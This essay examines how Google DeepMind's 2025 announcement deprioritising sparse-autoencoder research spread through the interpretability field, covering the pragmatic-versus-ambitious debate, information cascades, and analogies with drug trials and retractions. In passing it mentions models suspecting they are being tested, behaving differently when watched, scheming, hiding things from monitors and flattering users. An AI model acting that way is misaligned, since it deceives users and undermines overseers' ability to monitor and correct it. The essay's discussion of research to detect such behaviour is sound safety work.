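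Those examples are mostly theoretical, and the rest of the scope statement makes a result like the one on SAEs an even poorer fit. A paper's main claim must remain significant without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors decline without review any interpretability paper that reports findings about a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. A comparison of probes on Gemma 2 9B would probably fail that test. A much better fit would be a theorem about when an SAE cannot recover the right concepts, generalising the case in which dark red and salmon produce the same activation.

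The Alignment Journal's plans for reviewing would suit negative results well. For each accepted paper, a reviewer will write a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. Readers could learn from it whether the team knew what it was doing, which is the most important question about a failure. The journal also intends to pay reviewers and considers an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable. It estimates that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. A team with a failed project has already spent most of that, so a careful write-up and review would add fairly little to the total cost.

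Even a journal that welcomed experiments of this kind could review only part of a deprioritization announcement. Reviewers can check how a probe performed, but they can't judge whether the team's researchers should work on model diffing instead. A team could submit the experiment to a journal and immediately post its decision and data on a forum, so that other groups can plan without waiting for the review.

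## Whether one team's decision is a reason for others to change course

A team that announces it is leaving a method is describing its own plans. Advising others to leave it too requires further reasons, because they have different skills and alternatives. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team mostly described its own plans, though it also speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, however, eight team members called on researchers in companies and universities to change their approach as the team had.

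### What a team's choice depends on

A university group can accept all of the team's findings about SAEs and still be right to keep working on SAEs. As in the earlier numerical example, failed tests give a group reason to switch only if it has a better alternative.

The projects that researchers could do instead differ a lot between a company and a university. Google DeepMind's researchers could read the transcripts that Gemini 3 Pro produced during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. They found some odd behaviour, including signs that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested. Researchers outside the company can't do this project because they don't have the transcripts.

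A group's computing power can be a reason for or against following the team's decision. Few academic groups have enough to train SAEs for a large model, but they can use the ones that companies release. Prompting and probing need little computing power or engineering, so the team thought its advice to try simple methods first might help outsiders even more than insiders. Groups also have different amounts of time. People who must audit a model before its release next month can't wait for a method that needs five more years, but a doctoral student may have about that long to work on it.

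The team made an exception on these grounds to its own advice, which is to explore freely for about two weeks and then look for an objective task on which to check any insights. Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic works more loosely. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays, and went on for a month or two without a definite goal. The researchers then noticed that the main direction in which the model's activations varied seemed to correspond to this character. This gave them something to test, such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to jailbreak.

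If Lindsey's team had insisted on a test from the start, the project might have gone nowhere. Google DeepMind thought the team could work without one at first because it was among the first to see inside new frontier models and had very good judgement about which leads to follow. Google DeepMind expected few of its readers to be in the same position.

### What the team gave up and what it advised

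The team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, known in the field as ambitious interpretability. Its new, "pragmatic" approach starts from the aim of making artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, turn out well. Researchers choose an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that they can attempt on today's models. For example, if the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it. A proxy task is much like a downstream task, but the team added the North Star because a method can succeed at a downstream task without producing anything important.

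The team used its own SAE research as a cautionary case. It had hoped that SAEs would give a readable version of any activation, but larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, and the error showed no sign of going away. The team learned more from proxy tasks. SAEs were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as latents that respond to whether the model knows facts about a person or place. Once researchers knew which concept they wanted, building a dataset for it worked better than using SAEs. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs likewise did not beat simple steering.

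The team also considered how crowded SAE research was. It wrote that a researcher could have a large impact much more easily on reasoning models, which fewer people had studied, than on SAEs. It was still excited about SAE research aimed at a problem such as finding evidence that a model is scheming, but added that this wasn't very neglected either. Unlike a failed probe, which is evidence about how well SAEs work, crowding becomes a weaker reason to leave SAE research as more people leave.

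The team's advice was for the "marginal" researcher, the next person to choose a project given what everyone else is already doing. The team claimed that this person would be more likely to have an impact by testing ideas on safety-relevant tasks in modern models than by attempting full reverse-engineering. It described ambitious work as "one bet among several" and did not ask for it to stop.

The team also stated its assumptions, which were that a researcher's main priority is for AGI to go well and that the work should pay off within about ten years. It thought either belief was enough to support part of the approach. It also thought there was a fair chance that AGI would arrive in two to five years, and it valued work that would be ready by then because it most wanted to influence those cases. Someone confident that AGI is much further off would not share this urgency. The advice also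 works better if the first dangerous systems resemble today's language models, although the team pointed out that nearly all experimental safety research rests on the same assumption.

The advice on choosing problems depends heavily on these beliefs, but the advice on checking results hardly does. A researcher who just wants to know how networks work has little use for a North Star. But if that researcher claims that a latent represents some concept, it is still worth predicting what changing the latent will do and then testing the prediction.

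### Whether important discoveries can be planned

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected to this style of reasoning in a comment below the statement. Ngo argued that the most important scientific advances mostly come from open-ended curiosity, and that hardly anyone could have predicted their uses. Newton could not have explained how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it. If researchers keep only the projects with a clear route to impact and a payoff within ten years, they will reject projects like Newton's along with the useless ones.

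Ngo was also worried about newcomers. Older researchers who have abandoned the search for a fundamental understanding of intelligence at least remember what they were looking for. The next generation might give up on it "before they even know what they've given up on". This concern bears directly on announcements by prominent teams, because a student may hear that a goal is unrealistic before hearing why anybody wanted it. (Most of Ngo's comment was about other parts of AI safety, and Ngo later said that pragmatic interpretability was not a central example of the problem.)

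Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the incremental work Ngo was criticising, and that many people think such work can substantially reduce the risk. Another commenter agreed but did not expect anything to "solve" alignment. Ngo doubted that a broad set of incremental efforts would reliably help, and preferred principled work that might reveal something basic about intelligence and whose success researchers could recognise in advance. Ngo and Shah therefore disagreed more about what kind of work reduces the risk than about interpretability. Someone who agrees with Ngo on this could accept all of the team's findings about SAEs and still have a reason to reject its advice.

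One weakness of the appeal to Newton is that people remember the curious researchers who succeeded. Many others presumably followed an open-ended question for years and found nothing, and a fair estimate of the value of curiosity has to include them. The team made a similar point when it wrote that the hard part is working out which ideas are great, not persevering with them. Another commenter observed that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that deep learning took off when the field set that question aside in favour of measurable performance.

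The team answered, "We think this might be true!" when asked whether it was trading breakthroughs for quick wins. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work there should be, but agreed that some of the field should do it. They expected the field to have too much of it by default because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. They also described the two weeks as a checkpoint, and accepted that some projects, such as work on new network architectures, need longer.

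David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, answered the statement in a talk at a NeurIPS workshop. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares pragmatic interpretability to the spectacles that Venetian glassmakers were selling in 1600, which were enormously useful. In 1609 Galileo built a telescope and improved its magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. The Venetian senators doubled his salary when he showed them ships fifty miles away. He had no practical reason to point the telescope at the sky, but he did, and found the moons of Jupiter.

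A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idly curious, since he had long worked on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and added a passage about Galileo's interest in the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. The corrected story is easier to reconcile with the team's advice. Galileo had a definite question that observations could help answer, so he would have done well on the requirement to check one's insights. But he would have struggled to name a practical benefit within ten years.

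Bau also had different goals from the Google DeepMind team. He divides his laboratory's research into detecting deception, helping people understand a world full of AI, and studying what thinking is. He considers helping people understand that world the most important, while the team's examples are mostly closer to detecting deception. The team's choice of problems therefore gives someone with Bau's priorities little reason to change course.

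### Whether full understanding is still worth attempting

Four days after the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team defended the goal that Google DeepMind had given up in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao wrote in a personal capacity and gave two reasons for wanting to understand a network fully.

When several explanations fit a model's behaviour equally well, for instance because the model may be scheming, researchers who understand its mechanism can decide between them. Gao compared the usual experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows the program's whole state, so a programmer using one often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expected AGI to look very different from current models. A safety method may stop working without warning if nobody knows why it works, whereas people who do know have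 some idea which changes would break it.

Gao agreed with Google DeepMind that research needs feedback, but thought ambitious work already had it. Researchers can write an explanation of when each feature in a network should be active, replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanation, and see how much worse the model performs. They can also find a circuit, the set of parts that supposedly produces some behaviour, switch off everything else, and check whether the behaviour persists.

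Research on circuits had progressed considerably. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. By 2025, Gao and colleagues could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They used new models that they had trained to be easy to interpret, so the comparison is not exact. Gao hoped to produce a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and to learn from it how to make the next one.

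Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures Gao could think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones in the meantime. Google DeepMind's team had spent months of 2024 improving a weaker measure without knowing how much the improvement mattered. The team wanted to judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, as it did other work, while Gao wanted to judge it by how much of a model it explains. An outsider could sensibly ask for both, although a method that rigorously explains 5 per cent of a model might fail every practical task for years and still be on track.

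One commenter doubted that the goal of "full understanding" was coherent, because no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and even a confident answer to a single question requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network. If the phrase only means more reliable answers than pragmatic methods give, the commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious. The commenter still liked most of the research that Gao described and wanted it in the field's portfolio. Another commenter argued that pragmatic methods have limited potential, because a model under pressure to satisfy a monitor may learn to hide things from it. This commenter considered research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI, and so thought it could be worth staffing even if it looks weak today.

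In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gave ambitious work some encouragement. The team had listed superposition among the reasons complete reverse-engineering seemed far off. Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons are legible. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 per cent of the neuron responses examined had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related ones, and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata began at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model.

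Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from knowing how a model carries out a long task. But if the hypothesis is right, one of the premises behind the 2025 advice was too pessimistic, and the evidence came from returning to neurons, which much of the field had abandoned for SAEs and similar methods.

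Christopher Potts of Stanford defended interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), published in August 2025, before the team gave its advice, so he was answering sceptics in general. He recalled that researchers had once mocked neural networks as a dead end and treated text generation as a niche topic. Because he had seen several such reversals, he was wary of steering people away from any whole area and preferred to argue claim by claim. This history is a good reason for humility, but it can't be used to predict which neglected field will recover next, and plenty of unfashionable ideas have stayed unfashionable for good reason.

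Potts felt that interpretability still had no success story in safety. In 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knew, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without analysing its internals. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would put most of his near-term effort into having people and AI systems attack it. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, for when such tests begin to fail. He thought that even people who would rather wait and see should hope that somebody else was willing to work on interpretability without waiting.

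### Advice for the next researcher and advice for everyone

Potts's last point is about how a field divides its people, not how one person should choose. Suppose a field has ten interpretability researchers. The first to do pragmatic work adds 10 units of value, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth, because the first people take the best problems. Ambitious work is slightly less valuable, so its first researcher adds 9 units, its second 8, and so on. Two of the ten currently do pragmatic work and eight do ambitious work.

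| Pragmatic | Ambitious | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 63 |
| 3 | 7 | 69 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 |
| 6 | 4 | 75 |
| 8 | 2 | 69 |
| 10 | 0 | 55 |

A prominent team now advises researchers to move to pragmatic work. This is excellent advice for the next person to move, since the field loses 2 units and gains 8. But all eight ambitious researchers read the same post, and as far as each can tell, they are that next person. If all eight move, the total falls to 55, which is lower than if none had. In this example, the harm comes entirely from everyone moving, not because pragmatic work is worse. The first pragmatic researcher is worth more than the first ambitious one, the second is worth more than the second ambitious one, and so on.

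The right advice also depends on where people are already working. If the field had started with six pragmatic researchers and four ambitious ones, the first move would have reduced the total from 75 to 73. Google DeepMind's team said it was pretty hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded. The team had the impression that most people in the field favoured curiosity-driven basic science, but that is a broader category. The team gave no figure for the share of researchers who should stay with ambitious work. With even a rough figure, such as a third, readers would have known when to stop following the advice.

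Without such a figure, the eight researchers in the example would do quite well by each tossing a coin to decide whether to move, which would give an average total of 73, close to the best possible 75. In practice they can do better than that, because they aren't interchangeable. Those with access to a frontier model or a talent for designing experiments should move first, and someone halfway through a promising proof should probably stay. The team's advice to consider one's comparative advantage therefore guards against too many researchers moving in response to its general call, provided that readers take both seriously.

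The example leaves out two features of real research. Some projects need a minimum number of people. If ambitious work required four researchers to build shared tools and check one another's circuits, leaving two of them on it might achieve nothing. Methods can also fail together. If Gao is right that many pragmatic methods will eventually break, a field that has put everyone on them may lose them all at about the same time. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda's view of interpretability had shifted from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". A field can pursue both kinds of prospect, though one person has to choose between them.

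The real field also has more than two options. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published later in December 2025 as a reply to both visions, proposes training AI assistants to do the interpreting. In its main example, one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another must answer questions about the model's behaviour from that list alone. The list is sparse so that people can read it, and this reason holds whether or not sparsity is the right answer to superposition. Somebody leaving SAE research could use much of their experience on a project like this without joining either side.

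On 3 December 2026, a year after Google DeepMind's statement, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted substantially toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's main aim had long been to understand networks fully. Some of its reasons for the shift apply to other teams too. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what models write may reveal less, and tools that look inside them become more valuable to everyone. Other reasons are specific to a company that has to investigate its own models' misbehaviour, including attacks on real computer systems.

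For a student choosing a project, Lindsey's point about hidden reasoning makes pragmatic work more valuable, but the departure of a large team from ambitious work leaves more of the best problems there unclaimed. Advice that was right for the next researcher in December 2025 may still be right a year later, but the only way to tell is to check again who is working on what.

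## How an announcement spreads through the field

### From a forum post to a reading list

Smith and colleagues published their statement on 26 March 2025 on the Alignment Forum and on LessWrong, a larger discussion site where Alignment Forum posts also appear. They also put a copy on Medium, a general blogging platform. The title included "negative results" and "deprioritising SAE research", so anyone who saw only the title learned roughly what the team had found and decided, though not how firmly.

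Researchers argued about the statement on X, and Marks copied part of that argument into the comments on LessWrong. Tom McGrath wrote that he was attached to the goal of interpretability, not the details of the method, and that unsupervised learning was the only way to learn something new. As the discussion continued on LessWrong, Marks guessed that only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value came from discovering problems nobody had anticipated, and suspected that Nanda attributed nearly all of it to such discoveries. People who read these comments knew that well-informed researchers disagreed about what the results meant.

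LessWrong's moderators curate, or feature, some posts. The moderator who curated this one liked that the team had reported negative results, had changed direction because of them, and seemed "pretty well-calibrated about the extent of the update". Someone who still believed in SAEs could admire how the team reported its decision for the same reasons. Curation also gave the team some credit for reporting a failure.

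Curation also brought the post listeners, because the audio feed "LessWrong (Curated & Popular)" carries every curated post, along with any that readers have voted above a certain score. Its version, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025), lasts about 57 minutes. The summary takes 90 seconds near the start, and the strategic conclusions end just before the fourteenth minute. The probing results begin almost 13 minutes later. Someone listening on a short commute would hear the decision and the general reasons for it, but not the experiment.

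The statement also appears in the formal literature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) includes it in its bibliography under its full title. The *Sparse Coding* entry in Arb Research's yearly *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* for 2025 lists it as one of five critiques of the method. The review is partly for newcomers choosing a topic, so some of them will have seen the statement there before reading any SAE research.

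The findings behind the decision also spread as tests. The maintainers of SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs, added one based on the unlearning experiment by Farrell and colleagues. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), they later added another based on the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues used. People who design new SAEs can now run these tests without knowing what any team decided to work on.

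Mentors are the hardest channel to observe. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* mentions that Kantamneni and Engels did their probing study in Nanda's group at the MATS training programme. Engels later co-authored Google DeepMind's December 2025 strategy document. A mentor who has lost interest in a method can stop suggesting projects on it. A student who sees a list of topics without SAEs may never learn that the mentor made a decision the student could have disagreed with.

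### Why people may follow against their own evidence

One statement can move many people even if each of them has some reason to doubt it. Take a researcher who thinks that SAEs are as likely as not to be worth a year's work, and who has run a few experiments. Experiments like these point the right way 70 per cent of the time. A prominent team's announcement is right 85 per cent of the time, because the team has more people and has tried more things. (Both figures are invented.) The team announces that it is leaving, but the researcher's own results favour SAEs. The odds that SAEs are not worth the year are then

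$$\frac{0.85}{0.15} \times \frac{0.30}{0.70} \approx 2.4$$

which is a probability of 71 per cent. The researcher leaves. If the researcher's own results had also been bad, the probability would have been 93 per cent, and the researcher would have left then too.

Because the researcher would have left the area whatever their own experiments showed, a colleague who sees them leave learns nothing about those results. The colleague has only the announcement and their own private experiments, as the researcher did, and leaves for the same reason, and so does everyone after them. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people follow earlier public choices regardless of their own evidence.

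Each researcher in the example has good reason to follow the announcement, since doing so makes them right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if they rely on private experiments alone. But it also means that everyone is right or wrong together. If a hundred researchers each followed their own results, about 70 would choose correctly whatever the truth was. If they all follow the announcement, there is an 85 per cent chance that all hundred choose correctly and a 15 per cent chance that none do.

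In that bad case, about 70 of the hundred researchers have results that favour SAEs, but each sees only what the others do. Three of these 70 could escape the cascade by sharing their results with each other. Two favourable results lower the probability that SAEs aren't worth the year to 51 per cent, and a third lowers it to 31 per cent.

An announcement can start a cascade, but the argument it provokes can also bring out private evidence that stops one. Some private evidence came out after the 2025 statement. One commenter described tests from the 2023 MATS programme that had anticipated the steering results of Wu and colleagues. In those tests, linear probes classified well but steered badly, and difference in means did better. The tests had appeared only as a single figure in another paper. Marks admitted to leaving opinions about which applications suited interpretability in "cranky google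 doc comments and slack messages", and later published a post on the subject.

A cascade also breaks when somebody with strong evidence visibly stays. Suppose a second team, whose evidence is right 90 per cent of the time, carries on with SAEs. Given both teams' choices, the chance that SAEs aren't worth the year is 39 per cent. That chance falls to 21 per cent for a researcher with favourable results, who stays, and rises to 60 per cent for one with unfavourable results, who leaves. Researchers are acting on their own evidence again, so others can learn from what they do.

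Within days of the statement, Conmy mentioned "today's progress" on cross-layer transcoders in the exchange on X. Anthropic was using these relatives of SAEs to trace how a model arrives at an answer. Conmy found the work exciting but saw "a lot of ifs" before it would help with safety. Anyone following the field could see one leading team cutting back on SAEs while another was investing heavily in a closely related method.

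How confident the announcing team sounds also matters. If readers took an announcement to be right only 60 per cent of the time, the researcher with favourable results would see a 39 per cent chance that SAEs weren't worth the year, and would stay. The calibration that the curator praised is therefore useful in practice. But Smith and colleagues gave no figure, and readers may judge how reliable an announcement is by the team's reputation rather than by the wording.

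Repetition can make an announcement seem better supported than it is. A researcher might hear about the statement on X, from a podcast, from a mentor and in a bibliography, but all four reflect a single judgement by eight people who work together. Anyone who mistakes them for four independent judgements, each right 85 per cent of the time, will be 99.9 per cent sure that the statement is right.

People may have come to SAEs through a cascade in the first place. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), mainstream interpretability researchers adopted them within a year of the first paper on toy models of superposition. In *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year*, a collection of practitioners' views from July 2024, Nanda called SAEs "a really big deal" and said many of the top teams were focused on them, but added that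 they had not yet conclusively proved themselves. The list of funders for SAE work in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) began with "everyone, roughly".

If many of these people had taken up the method because the top teams had, their numbers were weak evidence that it was good. A group that forms this way can also break up quickly. Each member has only modest evidence that the method is worth working on, so one credible public signal against it may be enough to make them leave.

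### What drug companies do when a rival quits

The cascade model shows what could happen, but not how strongly people react in practice. Drug development has better data on this than AI research because companies disclose when they stop testing a drug. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects, each testing one drug for one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger measured how much more likely a company was to end its own project in the two quarters after a competitor ended a similar one.

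| The competitor's project | Change in the rate of ending one's own |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | up 109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | up 17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | no significant change |
| Any of these, pooled | no significant change |

When a competitor leaves, the remaining companies can hope for a larger share of the market, which is a reason to continue. But companies were more likely to stop when the competitor's drug worked the same way as theirs. In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that a cancer drug called an IDO inhibitor had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO inhibitor and cited Incyte's failure as context. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO inhibitor, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

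The 109 per cent rise is from a low base, since companies ended only about 1.2 per cent of projects in an average quarter. Doubling that rate for two quarters means that roughly 5 projects in 100 stop instead of 2 or 3. Companies with a drug in phase III, the last stage before approval, didn't react to phase II failures at all. They had already seen their own drug pass a serious test, so they presumably had less to learn from another company's result.

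Some of these companies might have stopped anyway, because two drugs with the same flaw can fail separately at about the same time. Krieger checked for this and found no rise in exits before the competitor's news, which suggests the news influenced the decisions to stop. But exit rates can't show whether the companies were right to stop, since nobody finds out whether an abandoned drug would have worked.

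If these results apply to SAEs, they suggest that the 2025 statement should have had the most influence on groups using SAEs to monitor language models for harmful requests. It should have had much less influence on groups using them to study proteins or medical images, and hardly any on groups with a working application of their own. Krieger's events are comparable to deprioritization announcements because both are decisions to stop. The stakes differ, however, since a drug company can lose tens of millions of dollars by continuing for too long, while a doctoral student loses a few months. Researchers might therefore be more influenced by what is fashionable than drug companies are.

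Krieger's results also suggest that there is less herding in a crowded field. The weaker reaction to failures in other diseases almost disappeared among companies with more than five competitors testing the same mechanism. These companies could wait for the next result. Similarly, a group working on SAEs in early 2025 could expect many more tests of the method within months.

### What retractions do to the papers around them

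A retraction is a stronger signal than a deprioritization announcement, but economists have measured how far its damage spreads. In *Retractions* (2014), Azoulay, Furman and colleagues studied 1,104 retracted biomedical papers and about 60,000 earlier papers on closely related subjects, identified by keywords that professional indexers had assigned. They compared these with other papers from the same journals.

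The retracted papers lost 69 per cent of their citations. Related, unretracted papers lost about 6 per cent, and the loss grew over the following years. The related papers did not lose citations when the retraction left the findings intact, for instance because the publisher had printed a paper twice. Researchers were therefore paying some attention to the reason for the retraction.

Where the retracted findings were clearly worthless, fewer people entered the subject afterwards, with an estimated 27 per cent or so fewer new papers and about 74 per cent less money from the US National Institutes of Health. The second figure probably overstates how much funders cut back. Azoulay and colleagues counted a grant towards a subject only if it led to a paper on that subject within three years, so measured funding would also have fallen if researchers had received the same money but changed topic.

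Researchers may have cited related papers less because they learned that the subject was less promising than they thought, or because they feared for their reputations if they stayed in it. The evidence suggests that reputation was at least part of the reason. Fraud reduced citations to related papers, but honest mistakes did not on average, even though the findings were equally unusable. Academics cited the related papers about 5 per cent less, while researchers at companies, who presumably care more about whether a product will work, barely changed how often they cited them.

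The retraction of a stem cell paper shows what a field can lose. In 2005, Woo-Suk Hwang announced that his team had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, but the journal retracted the paper within a year. Some researchers left the field. In 2007, a Harvard group showed that some of the paper's lesser claims contained useful insights into other ways of producing such cells.

The SAE announcement resembles the cases in which related work kept its citations, because Smith and colleagues reported disappointing results honestly and withdrew nothing. But retractions did the most damage in subjects where people had recently published a lot, at about 14 per cent compared with 3 per cent elsewhere, and few subjects in alignment were busier than SAEs in early 2025. A student might also avoid SAEs for fear that reviewers would find them dated. Better evidence about SAEs would do little to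 change that decision, because it would be a response to their reputation.

### What changed after March 2025

Plenty of SAE research continued after the statement. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimated that 50 to 100 people were working full-time in 2025 on sparse coding, its name for SAEs and similar methods. That would be between a twelfth and a sixth of the field's roughly 600 technical researchers. The review's separate entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 people were working on the approach that Google DeepMind's team had moved to.

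These estimates are too rough to reveal a moderate shift. The reviewers say in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) that they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. For example, SAE research could have shrunk from 95 people to 55 during the year without leaving the estimated range.

The review lists 43 works on sparse coding for 2025, and 17 of them share at least one author with the statement. Some of this work certainly dates from before the statement. Even so, the statement's eight authors contributed to two-fifths of the listed work, so their departure could noticeably reduce output even if nobody followed them. A later fall in SAE papers would show that other researchers had changed course only if it were larger than the eight authors' departure could explain.

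SAEs seemed to be gaining ground at the large machine learning conferences. *Why SAEs Suddenly Everywhere*, an anonymous set of notes from mid-2026, counts at least ten SAE papers at NeurIPS 2025 and five or more at ICLR 2026, and calls SAEs arguably the dominant method for understanding what networks learn. The papers' subjects include image generators, a medical pathology model and the correctness of computer code. These minimum counts come from an informal source, and without a matching count from before March 2025 they can't show whether growth had slowed. But they fit Krieger's finding that news about a technology has less effect on people who use it for something else. Many of the researchers publishing at these conferences may also never have seen the statement, which had spread mainly through channels that alignment researchers follow.

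Interest in SAEs continued through 2026. In February, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* described SAE-inspired methods as the most scalable and principled tools for breaking activations into features, though still inadequate. In May, Chanin called SAEs a core interpretability tool in a paper that listed MATS among its affiliations, so people connected with the programme were still working on them. *SAEScientist-Bench*, released in September, tests whether AI agents can do SAE research on their own.

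What happened to training and funding is less clear. Nanda's students would have felt a change first, but MATS has many mentors, and a programme can change its mix of projects without announcing it. A change in one funder's call for proposals would not have meant much either, when almost everyone was funding SAE research. Company teams, which did much of the largest work, don't depend on such calls.

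### Why counting papers cannot settle it

Even a perfect count of SAE papers before and after March 2025 could not isolate the effect of Google DeepMind's statement, because Wu et al. and Kantamneni et al. had published negative results in the two months before it. A researcher who gave up SAEs that April might have been persuaded by those papers without ever hearing of Google DeepMind's decision. The Google DeepMind team had itself changed direction partly because of those papers, so it and other researchers could have moved away from SAEs for the same reason.

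The timing also makes it hard to judge the statement's effect from conference papers. NeurIPS 2025 papers were due in May, about seven weeks after the statement, so most of the work must already have been under way. ICLR 2026 is a better guide because its deadline was in September, but by then researchers had also had six months to react to Anthropic's transcoder results. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released free SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, which made SAE research cheaper for everyone else and would tend to increase the number of papers in 2026.

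The number of SAE papers can also rise while their share of the field falls. If interpretability grew from 200 papers a year to 500 while SAE papers grew from 40 to 60, SAEs would have fallen from 20 per cent of the field to 12. Counts also depend on how work is labelled. A researcher who moves from SAEs to transcoders might count as having left or stayed, and McGrath preferred the term "interpreter models" to "SAEs". If AI agents become good at the tasks in *SAEScientist-Bench*, the number of papers will become a worse measure of how many people chose to work on the subject.

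Krieger could separate the effect of news from other causes because the data covered thousands of projects and many failures over 18 years. Alignment has one prominent statement about SAEs. The nearest equivalent would be to compare SAE research on monitoring language models with SAE research in biology, before and after March 2025. If the statement had an effect, the language model research should have fallen relative to the biology research. But the parallel negative results were also mostly about language models, so this comparison couldn't separate their effect from the statement's.

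A survey would help more, and the field is small enough to reach most of the people who published on SAEs in 2024. It should ask whether they stopped working on SAEs, when they stopped, and what they had read, heard and found in their own experiments by then. If many of those who left had favourable results, that would be direct evidence of a cascade, and the results themselves would be worth collecting.

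## How announcements come to be read as final verdicts

Many people learned about Google DeepMind's March 2025 statement from someone else's summary. Several of these summaries are still online, and comparing them with the original shows which words are missing.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, May 2025) opens its argument against the whole field with Google DeepMind's announcement. A newsletter and the website of the magazine AI Frontiers carried the essay under the same date, but with different opening sentences. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher who blogs as agarriga, summarised the announcement in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. A forum commenter gave the shortest summary while comparing the announcement with new work from Anthropic.

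| Source | Retelling | Original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Hiscott, newsletter | "deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability" | "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" |
| AI Frontiers, website | "deprioritizing work on sparse autoencoders" | "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" |
| Garriga-Alonso | "stopping work on them and starting to work on probes instead" | "SAEs will remain a tool in our toolkit" |
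| Forum commenter | "DeepMind says boo SAEs, now Anthropic says yay SAEs!" | "We do not think that SAEs are useless" |

### What each retelling lost

The newsletter described a move away from one method, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), as a move away from the whole field of mechanistic interpretability. The team was moving from SAEs to other interpretability topics, such as model diffing. A newsletter reader would have concluded that Google DeepMind had lost faith in the field. Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted to persuade people to do just that, arguing that the field had produced almost nothing in over a decade and that planners should "assume it will not work out".

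The website version names the right method and attributes the decision to researchers instead of the company. It still lacks "fundamental" and "for the moment". It is unclear which version came first, so the difference may not be a correction.

The essay's case does not depend on the announcement. Hendrycks and Hiscott also described other evidence, such as a months-long effort to find the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model responsible for one task. The parts researchers found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped develop and which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. They asked for mechanistic interpretability to get fewer resources, not for everyone to stop working on it.

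The essay prompted a reader to post a forum question, *SAE vs. RepE*, which quoted the essay's passage on SAEs and asked whether the criticism was valid and "focus should no longer be put into SAEs". Smith and colleagues had explicitly said they did not mean this. The reader also had reasons to doubt it, including an Anthropic experiment in which researchers changed a model's answer by weakening its latents for Texas and strengthening those for China.

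The replies restored much of what the essay had left out. One person thought it was uninteresting to apply SAEs to yet another model without a baseline, but worthwhile to work on SAEs' known defects or compare them with strong baselines. Smith and colleagues had recommended much the same. The replies also included a link to the original statement and a criticism of the Texas experiment. If the latents had separated the concepts cleanly, multiplying the Texas latents by zero should have been enough, but the researchers had multiplied them by −2 and the China latents by 8.

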